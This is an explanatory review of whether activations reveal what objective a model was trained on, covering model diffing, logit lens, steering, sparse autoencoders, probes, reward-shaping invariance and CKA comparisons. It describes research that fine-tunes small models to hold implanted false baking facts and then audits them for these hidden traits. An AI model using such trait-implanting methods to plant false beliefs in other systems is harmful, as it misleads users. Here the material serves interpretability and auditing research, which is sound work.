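# Whether neuron activations reveal which objective a model was trained on

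## The question, and the tools for reading activations

Two language models can have the same design and give much the same answers even though they were trained differently. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) further trained copies of OLMo 2 1B, a small open chat model, to give out eight false facts about baking. Two of these were that a cake bakes at 450°F (the right figure is 350°F) and that it goes straight from the oven into the freezer. Someone who asks the original and a copy for a bedtime story will see nothing odd. The difference appears only when the conversation turns to cake, and not in every answer.

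As a neural network turns an input into an output, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone who has the model's files can record. The question is whether activations alone reveal which of the two models had the extra training and, ideally, what that model learned from it. The usual alternative is a black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs and so covers only the prompts that somebody thought to try. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, notes that such tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

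### Two senses of "objective"

Papers on this subject use the word "objective" for two different things.

One meaning of "objective" is the training loss, the formula whose value training reduces. For a language model this is usually cross-entropy. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability *p* to the word that comes next, and the loss is the average of −log *p*. A preference loss such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares two responses to the same prompt and falls as the model makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Contrastive losses, which are common in vision, fall as a network gives similar vectors to inputs that belong together, such as a photograph and its caption, and dissimilar vectors to inputs that don't.

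The other is the target behaviour: what the training data or the reward pushes the model to do, whichever formula does the pushing.

Training loss and target behaviour can vary independently, as the baking models show. Szablewski and colleagues trained some of these models with cross-entropy on documents about baking and others with DPO on preference pairs, so the two groups share a target behaviour but differ in training loss. They also used DPO to give other models a preference for Italian food, so a DPO baking model and a DPO Italian-food model share a loss but differ in target behaviour. A method could be good at detecting one of these differences and useless for detecting the other.

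The literature doesn't use "objective" consistently. Szablewski and colleagues use "training objective" to mean the training method, which is not quite the same as the loss, because two of the three methods they list under that heading minimise cross-entropy but use different kinds of text (example chats and documents). *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses "finetuning objective" to mean what the model was taught.

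### Three tasks, two kinds of access

"Telling models apart" covers three tasks of rising difficulty.

Detection means determining only whether two models were trained on different objectives. Their activations will almost certainly differ, because further training changes a model's weights and the activations depend on the weights. To be good evidence of different objectives, the difference must be larger than the difference between two training runs with the same objective, or different in kind from it.

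Sorting means grouping models by shared objective, without having to know what any group learned. Given a dozen copies of OLMo, some trained on cakes and some on Italian food, a method should group them by what they were trained on and not by some incidental difference.

Naming means describing in words what a single model's training aimed at, without a list of candidates to choose from. Correct answers can vary in quality, since "something to do with baking" may be right but is too vague to be a good answer. For models trained on false facts, Minder and colleagues grade answers from 1 to 5, giving a 2 for the topic alone and higher scores only for particular facts.

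How hard naming is depends heavily on what else the examiner has. Often there is a reference model, usually the same model as it stood before the extra training. The examiner can then run both on the same text and subtract. If **h** stands for the vector of activations at layer ℓ and token position *j*, the activation difference is

δ(ℓ, *j*) = **h**(ℓ, *j*) in the fine-tuned model − **h**(ℓ, *j*) in the reference model.

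Comparing the trained model's activations with those of a reference model removes much of what the two have in common and leaves mostly what the training changed. Researchers call this model diffing. Without a reference model, the examiner has only the raw activations, which mix any trace of the training with everything else the model computes about the text, such as its grammar, its subject and the format of the chat.

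A reference model can be close to the model being studied or distant from it. Minder and colleagues compare each fine-tuned model with the chat model it came from. In some experiments they also compare it with the base model from before chat training, so the difference includes everything that chat training changed. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference. Detection and sorting involve several models by definition, so the distinction between the two access conditions matters mainly for naming.

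### Activations, layers and the residual stream

In the most basic kind of network, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum to get its activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a layer of three neurons whose inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's activation is 0.666. The last neuron's sum is about −3.02, so its activation is 0. The three activations form the vector (0.67, 1.57, 0.00), which is the input to the next layer.

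A model's weights are fixed after training, but its activations change with every input. Comparing the activations of two models therefore requires choosing text to run through them, and text about cake may reveal a difference that text about mountains does not.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token position. This is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with normalisation steps left out,

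h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ)).

"Attn" is the attention module, which moves information between token positions. "MLP" is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Each layer only adds to the token's vector, so the vector at layer ℓ equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

"Neuron activations" is a slightly loose name for what most methods read. A single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. In the residual stream, no step of the computation singles out individual entries, so a concept may lie along a direction that mixes many of them. Most tools therefore look for meaningful directions in the whole activation vector.

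### Fine-tuning and model organisms

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new data, usually far less than was used in its original training. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately fine-tuned to have a known trait. Because they know the trait, they can check a method's findings, such as a report that a model learned false facts about baking. Szablewski and colleagues describe each trait as a trigger (the user asks about cake) and a reaction (the model states the false fact).

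A common way to implant a false fact is synthetic document fine-tuning. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) describes a version in which a pipeline generates types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for documents of each type, then the full documents, which it critiques and revises. The model then trains on these documents, all of which reinforce the false fact. It sees many texts in which cakes bake at 450°F, but no instruction to mislead anyone about cakes.

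### Four tools

The logit lens takes a vector from the residual stream and returns a ranking of tokens. At the end of its computation, a transformer normalises the last residual vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives each possible next token a score, called its logit. The logit lens applies the same steps to a vector from an earlier layer, or to the difference between two models' vectors. If fine-tuning had shifted the vectors towards baking, "cake" would ideally rank near the top. These steps are built for last-layer vectors, so the results are less reliable for early layers. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, corrects for how representations change from layer to layer.

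To steer a model, a researcher adds a scaled copy of a vector to the residual stream while the model responds to a prompt, then compares the text with what the model writes without the vector. Minder and colleagues use the average activation difference between two models, computed at each of the first five token positions over 10,000 samples of ordinary text. Their prompts are unrelated to the training; one asks for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Too small a scaling factor has no effect and too large a factor produces gibberish, so they search for the largest one that keeps the text coherent.

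A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector and returns a short list of active "features", each with a strength. It is a small network in two parts. The encoder turns the vector *h* into a much longer vector *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder D rebuilds *h* from *z*. In the standard form, training minimises

‖*h* − D(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁,

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction and the second keeps down the number and strength of active features; λ sets the balance. The features arrive without names. A person or a language model has to look at the texts on which a feature is most active and guess what they have in common. A crosscoder applies the same idea to two or more models at once, to separate the features they share from those that only one of them has.

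A probe is a classifier, often a simple linear one, trained on labeled activations. For example, to test whether a model represents the language of a text, researchers can record its activations on German and non-German passages, train a probe to separate the two sets, and test it on passages it has not seen. Slocum and colleagues train "truth probes" on statements known to be true or false, then apply them to the implanted facts.

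A probe reads activations, as the logit lens does, but building one also requires knowing which property to look for and collecting examples with and without it. A probe for "this model learned false facts about baking" would require a set of models with that training and a set without, and nobody assembles those unless they already suspect that the model was trained on false baking facts. The comparison that matters is therefore between unlabelled inspection and labelled probing, both of which use activations.

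This distinction is not always clear in practice. When Szablewski and colleagues score the logit lens, they give the top 100 tokens to a language model that knows the trained trait and have it pick out the relevant ones. Their test for steering is stricter. An investigator model that does not know the trait reads the output and guesses what it is, and a second model grades the guess. A high logit-lens score therefore shows that the information is there for a reader who knows the trait, but not whether a reader who doesn't know it would have spotted it.

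### What else can differ between two models

Suppose a method does separate the baking copy from the original. It may have picked up something other than the objective.

Training data is the hardest of these confounds to remove, because different target behaviours nearly always come with different text. A model trained on many documents about cake may carry traces of the topic whether or not it learned the wrong oven temperature. One remedy is to hold the topic fixed, as in the preference pairs for the baking models, where the preferred and rejected responses differ only in the one false fact. Comparisons between losses have the same problem, because DPO needs pairs of responses and cross-entropy needs plain text, so changing the loss tends to change the data too. Szablewski and colleagues reduce this difference for their chat-style training by building the chats from the prompts and preferred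 responses of the DPO pairs, but their synthetic documents are still a different kind of text.

Detection may also depend on how strongly a model shows the trained behaviour. A model that inserts a false fact into most of its answers about cake may well be easier to catch than one that does so in a tenth of them, regardless of how each was trained. The usual measure of strength is the quirk expression rate, the share of responses to trigger prompts in which the trait appears. Szablewski and colleagues adjust the learning rate and the amount of data until variants with the same trait have similar expression rates, and they use a separate set of everyday prompts to check that the trait does not appear in other conversations. This removes the most obvious difference in behaviour, but they acknowledge that others remain.

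The random seed sets the order of the training data and, for a network trained from scratch, its starting weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed still end with different activations, so a study needs several runs per objective before it can attribute a difference in activations to the objective. Extra runs cost money, and Szablewski and colleagues repeated the training with three data orderings for the baking models but did not have the resources to do so for the other traits.

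Finally, architecture limits which comparisons are possible. Models of different widths produce activation vectors of different dimensions, which cannot be subtracted from one another, so researchers have to compare them indirectly, for example by checking whether both models place the same inputs close together. Even when a study makes no comparisons across architectures, its method may work only on the architecture it used. For this reason, Szablewski and colleagues built all three of their families of model organisms on both OLMo 2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B.

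## What activations can and cannot settle in principle

Reading activations can fail to distinguish two models trained on different objectives for two reasons. Training may have produced the same model in both cases, so that no examination of it can reveal which objective was used. The models may also differ in ways the recorded activations don't show, but the weights, a labelled probe or better-chosen text might still reveal the difference. Most of the theoretical arguments against reading activations concern this second case, although some have titles that imply a stronger conclusion.

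### Different rewards, same model

The clearest case of objectives that leave no difference comes from reinforcement learning, where training pushes an agent towards actions that earn more reward. At each step the agent takes an action *a* in state *s*, arrives in state *s*′ and receives a numerical reward R(*s*, *a*, *s*′). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy maximises the expected total reward, where a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and γ lies between 0 and 1.

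Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the optimal policies alone. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number (a "potential") and replace the reward with

R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The optimal policies stay the same because the added terms cancel. Over a whole run they sum to (γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + …, where the γΦ(*s*₁) in the first term cancels the −γΦ(*s*₁) in the second, and so on. This leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's total reward therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking is unchanged.

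Suppose a robot starts in a hall with potential 2, can pass through a kitchen with potential 10, and finishes in a state with potential 0, with γ = 0.9. Entering the kitchen earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. Going from the kitchen to the finish earns −10, which counts as −9 after discounting, so the total is −2. A robot that goes straight from the hall to the finish also gets −2. The bonus therefore makes no difference to which route is best, though someone who saw only the 7 might conclude that the designer wanted the robot to visit the kitchen.

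Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is safe in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that more changes are safe in a particular environment. If an action can lead to several states, a designer can move reward from one outcome to another as long as the expected reward stays the same. The designer can also freely change the reward for impossible transitions. The paper also proves that an ambiguity carries over to anything computed from the ambiguous object. A network and its input together determine its activations, so if two rewards lead to the same network, no one can tell them apart from its activations, outputs or weights.

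The theorem is about optimal policies, though, and two runs can reach the same policy with different weights. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives the extra reward with one that doesn't but starts from different Q-values, which are estimates of the total reward that will follow an action. If the potential function sets those starting values, both learners make the same updates, and their behaviour is indistinguishable under a broad class of policies. Their Q-values still differ, because the extra reward lowers the total available from each state by Φ(*s*). A network that outputs Q-values would therefore carry a trace of the potential, but one that outputs only actions need not. The surest way to get identical networks is to use the same random seed and two rewards that differ only on events that never happen in training,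 because every update is then the same.

If training on two different rewards produces identical networks, their activations cannot show which reward was used, and finding out requires the training records. The difference between the rewards doesn't matter for predicting what the model will do, because identical networks behave identically on every input.

### Identical activations, different functions

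Two models can also behave differently when a layer's activations match exactly. For example, a network might have two hidden units and one output, computed by multiplying each hidden activation by a readout weight and adding the results. If an input produces the hidden vector (3, 1), the output is 3 + 1 = 4 with readout weights (1, 1) and 3 − 1 = 2 with readout weights (1, −1). Two networks that differ only in these readout weights compute different functions, but recording their hidden layers cannot distinguish them because their hidden vectors match on every input.

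The same thing can happen in a language model. If fine-tuning changed only the later layers, the residual stream at the earlier layers would be the same before and after for any input text.

The example does not cover an examiner who records every layer, including the output, where the numbers 4 and 2 are themselves activations. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) points out that two models that behave differently must have different representations at the output layer, because identical ones would give identical behaviour. A full record of activations therefore contains a difference for any input on which two models disagree. But reading the output layer amounts to a black-box test, so it reveals the difference only if someone supplies such an input.

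Suppose fine-tuning added a single ReLU neuron whose weighted sum is negative for every text except those about cake. On a text about mountains, the neuron's activation is zero, so the original and fine-tuned models match at every layer, including the output. Comparing their weights would immediately reveal the new neuron. But ordinary fine-tuning adjusts many weights together and is unlikely to produce such an isolated change, so experiments are needed to measure how much the activations differ on unrelated text.

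### Different activations, identical functions

It is just as easy to build two networks that behave identically but have different activations. Rotating the hidden vector (3, 1) by 45° gives (1.41, 2.83), and rotating the readout (1, 1) by the same angle gives (0, 1.41). The output is 0 × 1.41 + 1.41 × 2.83, which is still 4 apart from rounding. Rotating both vectors together preserves their dot product, so the two networks agree on every input. Subtracting the original hidden activations from the rotated ones gives (−1.59, 1.83), a large difference that has no effect on behaviour.

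A measure that is unaffected by rotation, such as linear CKA (a score of how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs), would correctly score these two layers as the same. But rescaling a single unit can also leave the output unchanged. If we double the first hidden unit, giving (6, 1), and halve its readout weight, giving (0.5, 1), the output is again 4.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends in two-layer linear networks. Such a network computes W₂W₁*x*, where W₁ maps the input to a hidden vector and W₂ maps the hidden vector to the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged. The weights have even more freedom when the training data leave some input directions irrelevant or unused. On a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, Braun and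 colleagues chose weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant.

Similarity between two hidden layers is therefore poor evidence of similar function unless something restricts the weights. Braun and colleagues found that requiring robustness to small random errors in the weights is one such restriction. With these errors, the expected loss grows with the size of the hidden activations and of the readout weights, so both are small in the most robust networks. In those networks, the training data alone determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer. Requiring robustness to noisy inputs or good performance on new data does not have this effect.

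The proof covers every network that solves the task, including ones that training would never reach. When Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on images of handwritten digits, starting from small weights, its hidden layer reflected the task. They had to run a separate optimisation to make its activations form a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted classes. So a mismatch between activations and function is always possible, but ordinary training may avoid the extreme cases. An examiner who compares hidden layers is assuming that it does, and needs evidence for that assumption.

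*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture, neither of them built by hand. The first comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing parents from a set of 15. A small network generates each picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. The researchers converted a network that draws a skull to ordinary layers, then took the same architecture with fresh random weights and trained it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard method) to reproduce the image. The two skulls are effectively identical. Because the image shows a network's response to every pixel position, the match covers the networks' entire behaviour and not just a sample.

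The two networks look very different internally. Their inputs are positions in a picture, so each neuron's activations can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the SGD network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network may widen the mouth or close an eye, but in the SGD network it distorts the image. Kumar and colleagues chose which of these weight changes to print, though they also published the full set. They call the SGD network's pattern a "fractured entangled representation", meaning that the network handles one regularity with several disconnected pieces, and pieces that should be separate interfere with each other.

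Kumar and colleagues tested whether the patchwork was an orderly representation that only looked disordered because of the choice of axes, like the rotated vector above. They tried another set of axes using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They also moved the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The disorder remained, while the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways.

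This result is encouraging for telling models apart. No black-box test could separate the two skull networks, but their activations are visibly different. It doesn't establish that the objective caused the difference, because one network came from an evolutionary search with no fixed target and the other from SGD with a fixed target, so the objective and the search method changed together. Kumar and colleagues avoid blaming SGD in general, and they expect similar disorder from other methods that optimise for a single fixed goal. The experiment also shows why sorting models by target behaviour can mislead, since the two networks have the same final behaviour and very different activations. Part of the evidence comes from changing weights rather than reading activations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this gap between observation and intervention, where two representations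 can be equivalent in everything one observes and still differ under intervention.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Finding that activations differ is enough for detection, but to name what a model learned, an examiner usually has to break the activations into interpretable parts, for example with a sparse autoencoder. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, by Bushnaq, Chughtai and colleagues, criticises this step. It argues that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation will probably yield "features of the activations" rather than "features of the model". In the paper, features of the activations are whatever describes the activations' statistics most compactly, while features of the model are the variables that the model's later computations use, or more exactly the decomposition that makes the causal graph of the whole model as simple as possible.

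The paper supports the claim with small examples. Suppose a model takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and treats them as unrelated, but all the pairs in the data happen to lie on a complicated curve. The curve will appear in the activations because of the data, and an analyst may think it matters even though the model doesn't use it.

In another example, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four features will learn one for each combination, because training penalises active features and separate features for colour and shape would require two to be active at a time instead of one. The learned features therefore don't correspond to the two independent variables the model uses.

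The example closest to the two-unit network has ten ReLU neurons that together approximate *x*². The next layer reads only one direction in their ten-dimensional space, the weighted sum that gives *x*², and the other nine are by-products. Nothing in the activations identifies the direction that matters, because the readout weights determine it. This is easy to spot with one function, but Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions in overlapping groups. Decomposing that layer's activations might produce thousands of directions that look almost meaningful.

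One commenter on the post tried the *x*² example and found that PCA on the activations did not isolate the right direction, but PCA on gradients, which measure how the output changes as each activation changes, did. This supports the criticism and also suggests a remedy that takes little compute. Others replied that steering can show whether the model uses a feature. The authors agreed that steering gives some evidence, but said it cannot distinguish a true feature from a direction that is only close to one. Another commenter argued that an analyst who finds "red square" has still learned which concepts are present, even if the model stores colour and shape separately. The answer was that the same defence applies equally well to raw neurons, which represent the activations perfectly but which hardly anyone can interpret.

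Perhaps the best argument for continuing to study activations is a commenter's point that weights alone don't show what a model is about. A classifier's weights may separate A from B, but whether that is safe depends on what A and B are, and finding out requires looking at data passing through the model. When asked, the post's writers said it had no knockdown argument, which was why they put "may be" in the title.

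So the critique is a case for supplementing activations. The remedies it lists include using several layers at once, adding gradients and decomposing the weights directly. It describes crosscoders, which already draw on more than one set of activations, as a step in the right direction, but the standard version would probably have similar problems. Bushnaq also argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations at all, which would undermine the assumption behind sparse autoencoders more directly.

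This criticism is much more serious without a reference model. Activations on recipes will contain a lot of structure about baking whether or not anyone trained the model on false baking facts. With a reference model, subtracting its activations should largely cancel the structure that comes only from the text. What remains can show that the two models differ even if it doesn't match any variable the model uses.

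### Strong signals and faint ones

A feature that a model uses can be hard to find if it accounts for little of the activity. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about the same input. One answer is a linear function of the input and the other is highly nonlinear. The network learns both perfectly, including on inputs it has not seen, and reads both answers from the same layer in the same way. Yet the linear answer explains over 50% of the variance in that layer's activations, and the nonlinear one only about 5%. A plot of the main directions of variation shows clear clusters for the linear answer and no visible pattern for the nonlinear one.

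Grouping models by the overall similarity of their activations can badly mislead anyone trying to sort them by what they learned. In one study, researchers trained five networks on each combination of tasks and compared their layers with representational similarity analysis, which checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard task closely resembled networks trained on the easy task alone. Networks trained only on the hard task were not especially similar even to each other. When each network learned several tasks, those trained only on hard tasks resembled networks trained on easy tasks more than they resembled others trained on the same hard tasks, so grouping by overall similarity would have put the wrong models together.

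This happens partly because features learned earlier take up more of the variance, and training on the hard task first narrows the gap. It also happens because a nonlinear function can be computed in several incompatible ways, so two networks can reach the same answer through different activations. Similar biases appeared in transformers and convolutional networks, and features that were common in the training data also took up more of the variance than rare ones. A behaviour that a model shows only when someone mentions cake could plausibly produce a faint signal, although these experiments did not test that.

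The hard feature can still be read from the activations. The network's last step is a linear classifier that gets the hard answer right every time from those activations, so a linear probe with the right labels could do the same. Unlabelled inspection fails when it equates variance with importance. Lampinen and colleagues warn that ignoring variance altogether doesn't solve the problem, since all but two dimensions of that layer are irrelevant to the network's behaviour. Interventions alone don't solve it either, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found. The suggested remedy is to characterise the network's behaviour completely and then look for whatever the known features don't explain. This is hardly feasible for a chatbot, although it is for a network with two outputs.

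Lampinen and colleagues' worst case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system built that way would carry every intermediate result in its activations, but an observer without the key could not read them. The example proves that useful computation doesn't require readable representations. It is a poor guide to trained networks, though, because the technique is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such limits may partly explain why real systems tend towards simpler formats.

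### More than one explanation

The critics want an examiner to have all the activations, all the weights and the freedom to intervene. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether that would be enough to single out one explanation of how a network works. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search the possibilities exhaustively.

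The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own, and found 85. For each circuit, they assigned a logic gate such as AND or OR to every neuron, keeping only assignments consistent with the activations. This left an average of about 536 assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each placement by changing those values and checking whether the network's output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, in a total of 159 different placements.

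The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Even a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

The tests here included interventions as well as activations, yet they still did not yield a unique account of the mechanism under current standards. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether anyone needs a unique account, since an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control behaviour, and they propose stricter criteria for those who do need one. They acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but insist that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should demonstrate it.

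Identifying the behaviour a network has learned does not require identifying its mechanism. All 45,543 circuit interpretations describe the network as computing XOR, so an examiner who only wanted to know what it had learned could correctly pick any of them. But XOR has only four possible inputs, and the researchers could check them all. In a language model, two explanations might fit every prompt anyone has tried and still predict different behaviour on the next one, and these criteria would not show which explanation is correct.

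## Comparing whole layers of networks trained with different losses

In principle, networks with very different hidden layers can compute the same function, so experiments are needed to tell whether ordinary training leaves recognisable signs of the loss in those layers. Most of the evidence comes from vision, where researchers have many losses to compare. Image networks learn from class labels, captions, altered copies of the same picture or pictures with pieces missing, while nearly all language models start by learning to predict words. In these studies, "objective" means the training loss.

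### Scoring how alike two layers are

Two networks that started from different random weights have no common ordering of their units. Unit 5 in one has nothing to do with unit 5 in the other, so subtracting their activation vectors is meaningless. Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) avoids the problem by comparing how each network arranges a set of inputs. Run the same *n* inputs through both networks, put the activations of one layer from each into matrices X and Y (one row per input, one column per unit), and subtract each column's mean. Then

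CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed the measure for this purpose and related it to a more intuitive calculation. For each network, make an *n* × *n* table of the dot products between the activation vectors of every two inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, so it runs from 0 to 1.

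Suppose pictures of a cat, a dog and a car give the activations 1, 1 and −2 in a one-unit layer of network A. In network B they give 1, −2 and 1, so B groups the cat with the car. Multiplying the matching activations and adding gives 1 − 2 − 2 = −3. Each network's squared activations add up to 6, so CKA is (−3)² / (6 × 6) = 0.25. A third network, C, has two units and gives (0.6, 0.8) for the cat, the same for the dog and (−1.2, −1.6) for the car. The dot products between pictures are the same in C as in A, so CKA between A and C is 1 although the layers differ in width.

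Rotating or reflecting all of a layer's vectors, shifting them all by the same amount, or multiplying them all by one number doesn't change the score. Rescaling a single unit does, even if the network's output stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues chose these properties because they proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map generally can't tell one set of activations from another once a layer has at least as many units as there are input examples. They also argued that the relative amount of variation along different directions carries information, since networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on the directions of largest variation.

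A single similarity score means little without something to compare it with. If researchers already know which networks belong together, they can collect the scores for pairs from the same group and for pairs from different groups, and compute the separability

d′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √(½(σ²_within + σ²_between)),

where μ is the mean of the scores and σ their standard deviation. With a mean of 0.80 within groups, 0.60 between groups and both standard deviations at 0.05, d′ is 0.20/0.05 = 4, and the two sets of scores barely overlap. If both standard deviations were 0.20, the same means would give a d′ of only 1, and many pairs from different groups would look more alike than pairs from the same group.

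### Nine losses for one task

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, using nine different losses. These included softmax cross-entropy, the usual choice, and squared error, which penalises the squared distance between each output and a target value. Several others modify cross-entropy. Label smoothing, for instance, moves a little of the target probability from the right class to the wrong ones. The researchers trained eight networks per loss and used CKA to compare 18 of them, two for each loss. The two networks with the same loss differed only in their starting weights, so comparing them gave a baseline for how much networks differ even when the loss is the same.

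Networks trained with different losses were very similar for most of their depth. Consistent differences appeared only in the last third, from about block 13 onward. The share of nonzero activations, a much cruder measure, showed the same pattern. It was similar across losses in the early and middle layers, but in the penultimate layer it was 92.8% for softmax and under 25% for squared error and two other losses.

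Near the output, the differences are large enough to identify the loss. Kornblith and colleagues measured class separation, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between pictures of the same class to the average distance between all pictures. In the penultimate layer, it ranged from 0.349 for softmax to 0.845 for squared error. The nine losses' averages all differed from one another by at least 0.007, and the stated uncertainties were at most 0.0006. With these nine figures, someone could probably identify which of the losses had produced another network trained with the same settings. The settings must match because they can also change class separation. Raising the adjustable "temperature" of one of the losses, cosine softmax, from 0.01 to 0.08 moved class separation from 0.236 to 0.770, a range that includes the averages of seven of the other eight losses.

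Networks trained with softmax and squared error had similar accuracy on their own task, at 77.0% and 77.2%, but their penultimate activations were not equally useful for other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on these activations to recognise other things. On Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs, the classifier reached 60.3% accuracy with features from softmax training and 15.3% with features from squared error. When they instead fine-tuned the whole network on each new dataset, the averages over eight datasets were 86.2% and 85.6%. They attribute the smaller gap to fine-tuning, which substantially changes the last layers, where the losses had produced different features. A trace of the original loss found only in those layers may therefore not survive further training.

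### Training without labels

All nine losses rely on the same class labels. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues made a bigger change in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) by training some networks without labels. They trained three ResNet-50 networks with labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and three more with SimCLR, a contrastive method in which the inputs that belong together are altered copies of the same picture. SimCLR is self-supervised, which means it takes its training targets from the data instead of from human labels.

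Each block of a ResNet computes a change and adds it to the block's input, much as a transformer layer adds to the residual stream. Grigg and colleagues compared both the changes and the running totals they produce. Through the middle of the network, the running totals were very similar under the two kinds of training, but the changes were similar only in the earliest layers. Recording only the running totals would have missed this difference.

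The running totals also diverged quickly in the final layers. To find out why, Grigg and colleagues ran two altered copies of the test pictures through each network. In the SimCLR networks, the activations for the two copies became more alike with depth, especially towards the end, which the contrastive loss rewards. CKA between each layer and the class labels rose with depth in both kinds of network, but far more steeply at the end of the supervised ones. So each network's last layers fitted its own loss. The comparison doesn't isolate the loss completely, because the SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 passes through the data with strong alterations to the pictures, and the supervised ones for 300 passes with weaker alterations.

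*Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chung, Belinkov and Glass, 2020) varies both the objective and the architecture to see which matters more, which neither of the previous two studies did. It compares nine models trained on the same 960 hours of read speech. Some predict a future moment of sound, some fill in masked stretches, and some pick out the true future moment from a set of distractors. Within these objectives, the models differ in their building blocks (recurrent, transformer or convolutional) and in whether they read the recording in one direction or both.

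Every model's output was more similar to the outputs of models with the same objective than to those of any model with a different one. This held on two sets of recordings and under two similarity measures. Even the source of the distractors mattered more than whether a model was recurrent or convolutional. A recurrent model that drew distractors from the same recording was closer to a convolutional model that did the same than to a recurrent model that drew them from other speakers. Architecture also had some effect, since the future-predicting models became more similar to the gap-filling models when they could read in both directions. But these comparisons are of outputs, where the vision results suggest the objective's influence should be strongest.

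### Seven measures on 35 networks

CKA is one of several measures in use, and some separate networks better than others. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested how well seven measures separate families of image networks. They grouped 35 networks, all trained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, into six families. Four are supervised convolutional networks, self-supervised convolutional networks, supervised transformers and self-supervised transformers. The other two are ConvNeXt and Swin, designs that mix convolutional and transformer ideas.

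| Measure | How it compares two layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Correlates the two networks' tables of dissimilarities between pictures | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Takes the cosine similarity between tables of dot products | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Pairs up individual units, allowing for different numbers of them | 3.59 |
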